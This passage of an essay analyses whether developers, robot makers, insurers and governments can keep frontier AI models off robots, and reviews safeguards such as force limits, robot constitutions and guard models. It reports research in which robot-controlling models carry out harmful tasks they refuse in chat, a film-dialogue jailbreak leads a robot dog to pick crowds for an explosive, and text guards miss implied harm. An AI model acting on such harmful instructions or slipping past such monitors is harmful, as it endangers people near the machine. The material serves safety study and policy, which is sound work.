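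OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its users "or anyone else". Since November 20, 2026, services that give third parties direct access to its models have also needed its approval. An application doesn't need this approval merely because it contains an OpenAI model, so a robot maker could probably build GPT-6.2 Astra into a product without asking OpenAI.

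OpenAI does restrict models when it considers a danger serious enough. On September 1, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. The concern was that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Within about a week, an employee connected the model to a robot arm.

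OpenAI's plans would also make a general refusal awkward. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a robotics laboratory in February 2025, and that by January 2026 about 100 people there were collecting data to train a robotic arm in household tasks. Sources described the work as exploratory, but by the autumn chief executive Sam Altman was more definite. Asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, he answered "Both", according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. The company was advertising 19 robotics jobs in San Francisco, four of them for work on actuators. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to show the humanoid for the first time in 2027.

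Altman has also said that OpenAI will focus its robotics programme on data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that Altman called self-replicating data centres "within grasp". A robot that helps build the computers its own model runs on is close to what Bostrom wanted to prevent by removing an AI's manipulators. The break-up of OpenAI's robotics team in November makes the timetable less certain, but it hardly means that the company has given up on connecting its models to robots.

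Google is more selective about who gets its robot models. Google DeepMind works with chosen hardware companies and asks others who want to test the models to join a waitlist. The waitlist would let Google turn away a customer it distrusted, although companies also use waitlists for unfinished products. Google sells ER, the reasoning model that decides what the robot should do, more freely than the model that controls its movements.

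Developers may also not know what their models could do once connected. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a developer's tests before release can miss abilities a model gains only when somebody adds tools, equipment or a body. The cursor, for example, made Claude Mythos Preview much better with a robot arm. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think several companies in the supply chain need to coordinate to manage the risks of embodied models.

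A customer refused by one developer can go to another. It could also use a hosted model temporarily to collect training data for its own. Berman and colleagues suggest that a model that only occasionally succeeds at controlling a robot arm may still be a useful source of such data. A robot maker could keep the successful attempts, train a small VLA on them and close its account. Anthropic forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train intended substitutes for them, and it is unclear whether a VLA that only folds towels would count as one.

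### Robot makers

A robot maker can refuse more effectively than a developer in one respect, because it controls the machine. It can keep the API closed and design the robot to run only software the maker has approved.

Figure has already refused a frontier developer. According to Humanoid.guide, OpenAI joined the company's $675 million funding round in 2024 and supplied models for its humanoids, but Figure ended the collaboration in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that robots needed hardware and AI developed together. Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* describes Figure as betting on a robot "whose brain is built around its body", with data from each job used in the next version of the model.

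Figure's humanoids run on Helix, a much smaller model than frontier models. Figure appears to have made this choice for commercial reasons rather than out of caution, but the result is similar to a policy of keeping the most capable models out of robots. If more makers make the same commercial choice, they could keep frontier models off many robots without any policy. However, a company that refuses for commercial reasons will stop refusing when those reasons change. Figure might return to a general model if competitors' robots became much more capable with one.

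Many other makers have a reason to keep their controls open. Researchers buy a large share of today's humanoids, and laboratories have little use for robots they can't program. A maker that sold an open version to universities and a closed one to warehouses could protect the warehouses, at least until somebody installed the open version's software on the closed one.

### Models on the robot and models for download

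Developers lose much of their power to refuse when a model runs on the robot itself. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects many robots to work this way, because an on-board model doesn't have to wait for a distant server and keeps working if the connection drops. Self-driving cars already plan their driving on board for these reasons.

If the model runs on the developer's servers and a customer tries to get a robot arm to hit a colleague, the developer can record the requests, notice the problem and close the account. It can also compare the requests with those from other customers, and when it corrects a fault, every customer gets the corrected model. If the model runs on a robot in somebody's workshop, the developer learns of the attempt only if the robot reports it, and the owner can prevent that by disconnecting the robot from the network.

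The owner also has a copy of the model's parameters. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that this could make it easier to hack a robot model or to remove its guardrails by further training. About 200 examples are enough to adapt Google DeepMind's on-device model to a new robot, and a similar number might be enough to teach it a movement that Google would not have allowed.

Robot makers can encrypt the model's parameters and block unapproved software, as phone makers do. This would stop most owners, but it is less likely to stop a determined one, who can take the machine apart and work on it for months. A developer that supplies on-board models may therefore be unable to withdraw them later, so it has to choose its customers carefully.

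Developers of open-weight models cannot refuse the connection, since anyone can download their models. These models also limit what other developers can withhold. If a downloadable model can already sort parcels, a developer that refuses a parcel company withholds only what its own model could do better. Goemans and colleagues observe that governing AI through its models depends largely on the best proprietary models staying ahead of open-weight ones, which are harder to make safe after release.

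That lead can shrink even without a new open-weight model, because a weaker model often does better when it computes for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Robots have less room to do this, because extra tokens take extra time. If an arm needs half an hour to put a block in a bowl with a stronger model, a weaker one that needed the same multiple of tokens, generated at the same speed, would take 45 to 75 minutes. So if a developer refused the connection, the owner's robot would work more slowly and perhaps fail at some of the harder tasks.

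Robot developers already rely heavily on open-weight models. π0, OpenVLA and the first Helix each started from one. If every frontier developer had refused to deal with robot companies from the beginning, these three systems could still exist in much the same form, as long as somebody had released the models they started from.

### Buyers and insurers

A company that buys robots can refuse the connection on its own premises by prohibiting it in the purchase contract. It has reason to do so, because a robot that uses a cloud model sends pictures of the building to another company, and the buyer may have to compensate a worker the robot injures. Householders have a similar reason, since Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for actions Claude takes at their direction.

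The contract would also have to cover updates. In the future Isola describes, the maker can change a robot's intelligence remotely, or entirely in the cloud. A warehouse operator might approve a robot with conventional software in March and find a frontier model directing it in September.

Few buyers are large enough to influence what a maker offers to everyone else. If GXO insisted on robots without frontier models, Apptronik would take the demand seriously, because up to 1,000 robots depend on the deal. A restaurant that wanted one robot would have to accept what was on sale. A buyer's competitor may also gain by connecting its robots, which puts the buyer in much the same position as the two firms in the invented profit table.

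Insurers can reach more companies at once. Many businesses can't operate without liability insurance because a landlord, lender or customer requires it, so a common exclusion would affect even firms that have never thought about misaligned AI. Insurers had similar influence in the nineteenth century, when New England's factory insurers offered better terms to mills that installed sprinklers, and the use of sprinklers spread.

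In January 2026, the insurance-data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that American insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. Such a clause might well cover harm caused by a robot arm that moves on Claude's instructions. It is less clear whether it would cover harm caused by a VLA that outputs only movements, since the clauses were written with AI that produces text, pictures and similar content in mind.

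Insurers usually prefer to charge for a risk rather than refuse it. A suitable price could help by making each firm pay for the accidents it is likely to cause. But insurers need records of past claims to set that price, and robots run by frontier models have hardly any. Until then, insurers have to guess, and one that guesses too high will lose customers to one that guesses lower. The largest companies, such as Amazon, can probably also pay for their own accidents and do without insurance.

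### Refusing together

If no company can refuse on everyone's behalf, several might agree to refuse together. Withholding the top models would require the fewest companies to agree, but American competition law makes even a small agreement risky. A company may generally choose its customers, but an agreement among competitors to turn customers away can be illegal, even when the motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe engineering.

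Leading AI companies already face a lawsuit of this kind. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit isn't about robots, and it may fail, because similar public statements aren't the same as an agreement. But a joint promise to keep the strongest models off robots would give a future plaintiff much better evidence, since the agreement would be in writing.

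Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver for discussing safety wouldn't necessarily allow companies to jointly refuse customers.

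Commercial interests are probably a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the law. Google sells models for robots, OpenAI plans a humanoid, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, wants Grok to direct Tesla's Optimus, so at least three of the four defendants would have to give up their own plans. An agreement among the four would also leave Chinese developers free to supply everyone else.

Competitors can act together fairly safely by asking the government for a law. American courts generally protect such joint requests, even when the law would reduce competition. The developers could therefore lobby for a ban that they would not dare to agree on privately, and the ban would also apply to competitors who hadn't asked for it.

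### One robot or all robots

A developer can refuse to let any customer connect its hosted model to a robot, a robot maker can block such connections on every robot it sells, and a buyer can refuse them on its own premises. An insurer can deter customers who need its cover. For any particular robot, one refusal may be enough to prevent the connection.

Stopping every connection is much harder, because a connection takes only one capable model and one robot with accessible controls. Private parties would have to make either all such models or all such robots unavailable. They can't withdraw abilities that open-weight models already have, because nobody can recall the copies. Restricting the robots is at least conceivable for humanoids, because five makers account for most shipments, but those makers would have to close their robots to the researchers who are among their best customers. They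 would also have no control over the many robot arms that other companies sell.

The fourth premise is therefore true of private parties acting alone, and very probably of private parties acting together. The developers of the strongest hosted models can still deny robots the abilities that no downloadable model has yet, as long as hosted models stay ahead and all of these developers refuse the connection. None of the three leading developers now refuses it in general, and two are developing their own robot products.

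## What law and technical standards require

A government can forbid everyone on its territory to connect frontier AI to actuators, including firms that would never have agreed to hold back. The FCC used this kind of power in July 2026, when it shut new foreign-made humanoids out of the American market. The fourth premise of the erosion argument depends on whether governments use the same power against AI. Laws can govern whether an AI may command actuators at all or only how it does so, and nearly all the law on ordinary robots is of the second kind.

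### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including factory arms and warehouse humanoids. It excludes cars, weapons, machines built for the military or police, and some equipment for nuclear installations. Other laws have to cover these machines, which are much the same ones people would put first on a list for domain withholding.

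The EU's machinery regulation doesn't forbid an AI model to command a motor. Its strictest rules on AI cover safety functions, which protect people from a risk, for example by stopping a robot arm when somebody walks up to it. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning for a safety function, the manufacturer can't approve it without an assessment by an independent testing organisation, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains.

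Suppose a VLA controls an arm that packs boxes, a frontier model plans the work, and two devices can stop the arm if a person comes near.

| Part of the installation | Safety function? | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| VLA that moves the arm | No | The manufacturer |
| Frontier model that plans the work | No | The manufacturer |
| Light curtain that stops the arm | Yes, without machine learning | The manufacturer if it follows official standards, otherwise an outside body |
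| Learned camera system that stops the arm | Yes, with machine learning | An outside body |

The outside body therefore examines the AI that can only stop the arm, but not the AI that decides where the arm goes. This is reasonable for collisions, because a reliable stop protects people whatever the VLA does. But the stop wouldn't prevent the arm from packing drain cleaner in a carton meant for fruit juice.

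It is also unclear which models count as self-evolving. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before delivery, and only a few systems keep learning at work. If the term covers only those few, almost every VLA would fall outside it. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues instead that coverage under the regulation depends on what a system can do, not on when it learned. An official guide should help, though it won't be legally binding. On November 11, 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies, its editors hadn't agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

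Another clause, which comes closer to limiting the AI itself, says that a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines the task, so the clause's effect depends largely on how broad that definition is. "Packing boxes at station 4" is hard to reconcile with a frontier model that would also obey an order to fetch coffee, while "household chores" excludes very little. In *Embodied AI*, a review of American, European and British policy, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect robots to move freely through homes, shops and schools, and find no adequate process for certifying that such robots are safe there.

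The regulation also applies to some people who connect a model after the robot has been sold, as Isola expects many owners to do. A digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a hazard, or increases a risk, that calls for new guards or similar protection. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Connecting a frontier model to an arm that works beside people might count, but connecting one to a fenced arm probably wouldn't, because the fence already protects people from whatever the arm does. Householders who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

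### Machinery leaves the AI Act

The EU's AI Act was going to impose further duties on some of these systems from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, exempted machinery from most of the Act. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. In principle, the change spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

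Robots could therefore be sold under the new machinery rules for up to 18 months before the AI-specific rules apply. The AI-specific rules cover areas such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. None of them determines whether a model may command a motor. Human oversight here means that a person can follow what the system does and interrupt it, a much weaker requirement than approval withholding.

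The duties also apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a VLA may not be one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which date from May, before the change, explain the two conditions. First, the AI must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one. A safety component can be any part whose failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is only convenience, and smart door locks are given as a possible household example. A VLA that controls a heavy arm easily meets this condition. Second, the law must require an outside assessment of the product or an equivalent check. For machinery, that depends on a list that includes chainsaws, circular saws and vehicle lifts, but not robots as such. So an ordinary VLA seems not to be high-risk unless it also performs a safety function.

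The European Union bans some uses of AI, but legislators chose to regulate robots rather than ban them. The same regulation that moved machinery out of the AI Act also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

### Standards for predictable machines

Laws like the Machinery Regulation set goals, and technical standards supply the detail. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has officially listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

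The method starts with a list of everything that could go wrong. According to *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), the premise is that if engineers can map the path of an arm, they can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot that plans with a language model doesn't have a path to map. Barez and his colleagues presented harmful requests as film dialogue and got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive, a hazard that an engineer would be unlikely to list.

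Next, engineers give each safety function a target for reliability. A common target for robots allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a relay or a laser scanner, they can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. A neural network has no parts that wear out. It fails when it meets a scene it gets wrong, and nobody has a list of those scenes, so the only direct evidence is testing. If the true failure rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers need

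$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \qquad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3 \text{ million hours}$$

without a single dangerous failure. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would take 300 days. Those hours count only if they resemble the conditions the robot will meet later, and strictly speaking a new version of the model starts the clock again. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about two months.

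Manufacturers usually certify a simpler system that can stop the learned model, rather than the model itself. Standards written for predictable machines thus allow AI to control actuators but keep it out of the emergency stop. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, went slightly further and advised against using AI for fault correction above its lowest safety level.

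Even this approach is hard to apply to robots that balance. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its actuators once it has stopped, which would make a standing humanoid collapse. The power may stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". On Figure's humanoids, a trained network does the balancing. To keep the robot standing, that network would have to keep commanding the leg motors during an emergency stop, so AI would still control some actuators.

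### China and the United States

China, where most humanoids come from, has mainly tried to help the industry grow in an orderly way. In July 2024, Chinese industry bodies published voluntary guidelines in Shanghai that asked makers to ensure humanoids don't threaten human security. In late 2025, the industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids and embodied AI, with the founders of Unitree and AgiBot among its vice-chairs. The committee's framework, published in early 2026, covers computing, components, complete machines, applications, safety and ethics. Such standards may well make robots safer, but they may also make it easier to fit one company's model to another company's robot. A committee with robot makers among its leaders is unlikely to propose a rule against this.

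The United States has no federal workplace-safety standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and inspectors can refer to voluntary standards such as the American version of ISO 10218. Congress and the administration have paid more attention to where robots come from. A December 2023 law stops federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and bills in Congress would do the same for Chinese humanoids and other ground robots. The FCC's ban and the October proclamation on imports also concern suppliers.

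American policy that deals with autonomy itself has tended to accommodate it. Perlo and colleagues describe a June 2025 executive order that makes it easier to fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight, and a proposed federal programme in which makers of driverless cars would share details of how they train and supervise the cars. The programme would give regulators much better information, but it is meant to help them oversee these cars, not keep them off the road.

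### Power stations, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Governments have come closer to withholding AI from a few dangerous classes of machine. On December 3, 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run facilities such as power stations, waterworks and pipelines. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these systems. They also warn that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes.

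This is a narrow form of domain withholding. The guidance allows AI elsewhere in the plant, such as for predicting when a pump will need repair, and most of it is about how to add AI securely. It has no legal force, and owners don't have to report whether they follow it, so nobody knows how many do. Most owners have little reason to ignore it, because a conventional relay already shuts down an overheating turbine quickly and cheaply, and a language model would do the job worse.

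The best-known commitment is about nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement covers only that decision, so an AI may still analyse radar signals, suggest targets or help guide a missile. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had raised a false alarm would not violate it. The statement isn't a treaty, has no inspections and doesn't include Russia. Separately, American law makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

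There is no public evidence that either country has broken the commitment, though outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. There is some historical reason for confidence that both will keep it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, and by most accounts even that system left the last step to officers in a bunker. Governments want to keep the decision to launch for themselves, so they give up almost nothing by promising to do so.

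Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies do gain from them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so any state can block them. Draft texts would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and one produced in Geneva would bind only the states that ratified it.

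National policies also allow a lot of autonomy in weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't rule out a weapon that picks its own targets. China has supported a ban, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off once started.

Armed forces are already using autonomous weapons, though the talks have not produced a treaty. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that can complete an attack without a radio link to the pilot, because jamming often cuts that link. A rule requiring a person to control each strike would make these drones useless when the link is jammed, which is when their owners need them most. Without a treaty, no specific ban covers such drones, but the ordinary laws of war still apply to them.

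### Delay or permission

Manufacturers' complaints give some support to the view that regulation will slow integration. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European industry associations asked to delay the rules on learned safety functions by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that outside assessment was crucial for the safety of machines with these functions. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, and the rules are still due to start in January 2027.

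They did keep asking for more time to meet the cybersecurity rules, which they said would cost over €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a family of machines. For a maker that sells 2,000 robots of one design, that is €500 per robot. For a start-up that sells 20, it is €50,000 per robot, which could easily be most of the price. The companies were arguing for a delay, so their figure may be high. But regulation probably does hold back small makers, and in Europe that includes foreign ones, because they must comply to sell there.

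The case that regulation legitimises integration rests on the market access that compliant robots gain. Under the Machinery Regulation, a member state may not keep compliant machines off its market for reasons the regulation already covers. If Denmark decided that frontier models should stay out of warehouse robots because they might injure someone, it would have great difficulty justifying a general ban on safety grounds. It could still act against a particular robot that proved dangerous, and it could set rules to protect workers, provided that these didn't require changes to the machine that were incompatible with the regulation. Much of the power to keep frontier models out of robots therefore lies with the EU as a whole rather than with its 27 national governments.

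British law gives even clearer permission for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the driver, legally responsible while the car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues consider this a useful precedent for other robots. Barez argues that until regulators assign liability, market pressure will favour quick deployment over careful engineering. He is probably right that clear liability would make companies more careful. Insurers would also know whom to charge, which would remove one of the reasons cautious firms have for waiting.

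In the long run, regulation seems to do more to permit ordinary robots than to delay them. It delays them by a year or two at most, while a robot that complies can stay on sale for as long as the rules allow. But regulation also creates things that a later ban would need, such as authorities with inspection powers and records of the software on each machine. The Commission can also, without a new law, add robots to the list of machines that require outside assessment, although it can't use that list to prohibit them.

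The fourth premise is therefore too strong for governments within their own borders. The EU or the United States could ban everyone who sells or operates robots on its territory from connecting frontier AI to actuators, but neither has chosen to. The premise holds across borders because no government can impose a ban for another, and talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

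## Limits on actions in place of limits on access

A developer that connects a model to a robot can still restrict what the model does with it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they should stop most accidents. Some safeguards are physical limits on the robot's movement, such as its speed and force. Others concern semantic safety, meaning whether a movement is harmless in its context.

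### Force, speed and workspace

Physical limits rely on quantities that sensors can measure. If a model tells an arm to move at two metres a second and the limit is a quarter of a metre a second, the arm's controller slows the movement down. The controller also rejects targets outside the permitted workspace and stops the arm if it presses on something too hard. It applies these limits to every command, so they work equally well for a frontier model, a VLA or a faulty script.

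Some installations also keep a minimum distance between a moving arm and people. A scanner measures how far away the nearest person is, and the arm stops if the distance falls below

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's walking speed, $T_r$ is the time the system needs to react, $T_s$ is the time the arm needs to brake, $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the person, $B$ is its braking distance and $C$ is a margin for measurement errors. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 8 centimetres, then with a margin of 10 centimetres the distance is 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.87 metres.

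Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to clear the stove. It picks up a 1.5-kilogram pan of hot oil, carries it at 0.2 metres a second and sets it down on a low table without spilling. Holding the pan takes about 15 newtons, well under a limit of, say, 50. The table is inside the workspace, and the nearest person is three metres away. A few minutes later, a two-year-old pulls the pan down by its handle. The robot is already standing still, so an emergency stop would not help. It obeyed every limit on its movement but created a danger by leaving the pan within a child's reach.

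A rule against putting hot pans on low surfaces would require the robot to recognise a pan, judge whether it is hot and know that a child lives in the home. Other hazards, such as knives or bottles of pills, might need their own rules. Rules like these depend on understanding the scene, and force gauges don't provide enough information for that.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) ran similar tests on a real arm. GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm through software whose safety functions only trimmed movements that were too fast or out of bounds. Grover gave it three household tasks with an obvious danger, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and ran each five times. Astra refused none of the 15 trials. It completed four and failed the other 11 through clumsiness. Grover then showed the same model the same camera pictures and asked whether it would carry out the instruction.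 It declined all 15 dangerous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. So Astra could recognise the danger, but the control software never prompted it to consider whether to proceed.

### Rules written in words

Developers can try to limit a robot's actions by giving its model a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The best-known precursor is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes ways to generate such rules automatically, tailor them to a particular environment and amend them to improve the model's judgements. A constitution for a family kitchen might tell the robot to keep hot objects out of children's reach, but the model would still have to recognise when the rule applies and obey it.

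Google DeepMind tests this kind of judgement with its ASIMOV benchmarks. The second version, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) present in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has three parts. The first covers the risk and severity of injuries, using scenarios based on real injury reports. The second tests whether models stay within the limits of a particular robot body, and the third tests whether they detect danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, no major model had a constraint violation rate below 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, so current models may well do better.

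The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Parada says it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to what a robot's planning model has to do. Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 is its safest robotics model so far in following safety constraints and keeping a distance from people. But it describes an earlier model's ability to stop when somebody approaches as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

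Safeguards trained into models for chat have often failed when those models controlled robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models five dangerous tasks, first as text requests and then as robot tasks. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18 to 25% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the hand's position. Most refusals involved a human-shaped doll, which four of the six models declined to harm in most trials, according to *Inspect Robots* (2026).

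*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found more encouraging results for some models. It tested six models on tasks that combined an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene, such as a candle under a curtain. The overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm, but the whole increase came from the three open-weight models. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% throughout. One of them, Astra, had done badly in Grover's tests. It may have done better in Alt's because models there could use ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and could speak to the operator, while Grover's had to work out joint positions and could give up only if the goal was unachievable. If so, semantic safety depends on the control interface as well as the model.

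### Teaching a VLA to stop

A VLA can't refuse in words, so it needs another way to refuse. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations of refusal would help. They paired each dangerous task with harmless ones that required the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy instead of a knife. Without these pairs, a robot that dropped the knife out of clumsiness would look safe.

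The researchers first trained four vision-language-action models only on harmless tasks. As the models got better at these, they also got better at dangerous tasks, although their training included no dangerous instructions. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin standing in for a baby, π0 handed over the harmless object in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%. Across five kinds of task, it completed 46.0% of the harmless trials and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

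Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of recordings in which the arm approached the object and withdrew. Dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 2 of 500 trials (0.4%), while success on harmless tasks stayed about the same. This inexpensive change brought a large improvement, but the recorded refusals came from the same family of scenarios as the tests. Even within that family, most of the remaining failures in simulation were in tasks where the dangerous and harmless versions looked or sounded alike. A hot pan and a cold one would be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

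### A second model as a check

Developers can also have another model check the controlling model's instructions or actions, without changing the controlling model itself. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested text guards, models that screen written requests. They added harmful motives to the instructions for five ordinary kitchen tasks. In one, the arm was told to put cream cheese in a bowl because the user wanted a dog to fall ill. Each motive had three versions, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly. A simulated arm running π0.5 completed about 95 to 97% of the tasks in all three versions, as it did when the reason was harmless.

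| | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that the three guards flagged | 0–6% | 0–33% | 92–98% |
| Instructions that people recognised as harmful | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Runs that π0.5 completed without a flag | 87–95% | 66–97% | 3–11% |

The guards reacted mainly to wording. Karne and Balaji could make them stricter, but most guards stopped more than half of the implied-harm runs only at settings that also flagged about 10% of harmless instructions. At that rate, a household that gave its robot 50 instructions a day would get about five needless refusals and might well switch the guard off. If an instruction gives no reason, a text guard has even less information to judge it by.

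The two researchers also tried to detect harmful intent in the VLA's internal activity with a simple classifier. It scored almost 1 on the vision-language model behind π0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored about 0.2 lower on π0.5 itself when the harm was implied. Part of the near-perfect score may only reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that just counted words did nearly as well. Still, the drop suggests that training on robot movements makes harmful intent harder to detect inside the model.

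Guards that can see the scene do better. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to monitor the VLA, and it recognised 77% of dangerous situations on average. It caught every fire hazard but also flagged a third of the harmless tasks in that category. It missed every case of property damage, such as throwing away a wallet.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system for robots that frontier models control. A separate, fast model reviews the instruction, each proposed action, and moments such as opening the gripper. In one test, which resembles the pan example, the robot moves a heated pan onto a board, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. Without the reviews, the harm rates of six frontier models ranged from 9% to 77%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The reviews cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from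 11% to zero in 276 simulated runs and added less than 2% to the running time. On a real arm, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each, though for any one model this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 of 13 runs, partly because its movements were unstable.

### No undo and no safe halt

The same checks would protect better on a computer, where an owner can often restore a backup if a software agent deletes the wrong file. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, point out that no content filter can correct a robot's harmful action afterwards, and that even the right intervention may come too late. Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model as the reviewer, but it took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks.

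A developer can also test a software agent on an exact copy of the system it will work on, but a robot simulator only approximates friction, soft materials and people. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks with people present. On the real arm, neither model managed to hand a small knife to a person safely or move a cleaver around someone's hand, and in many trials they didn't start the necessary movement. The models were more cautious on the real arm than in simulation, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected a more useful robot.

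Stopping isn't always safe either. When Chen and colleagues' second model detects a hazard, it makes the arm hold its position. This makes sense before the arm picks up a knife, but not while it is holding a pan of hot oil over a child. A drone falls if it cuts its motors, and so does a balancing humanoid. The robot with the pan should probably put it at the back of the stove, but choosing that place requires the understanding of the scene that the emergency stop was supposed to make unnecessary.

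### Some objects but not others

After their robot tests, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another kind of limit. They called for better ways "to grant physical access with clear limits", so that a model can affect some objects and not others. A kitchen robot might have access to the plates and dishwasher but not the stove or knives. A tool as simple as an on-screen cursor can make a model much better at controlling a robot arm, so owners would have to review these limits whenever they added a tool.

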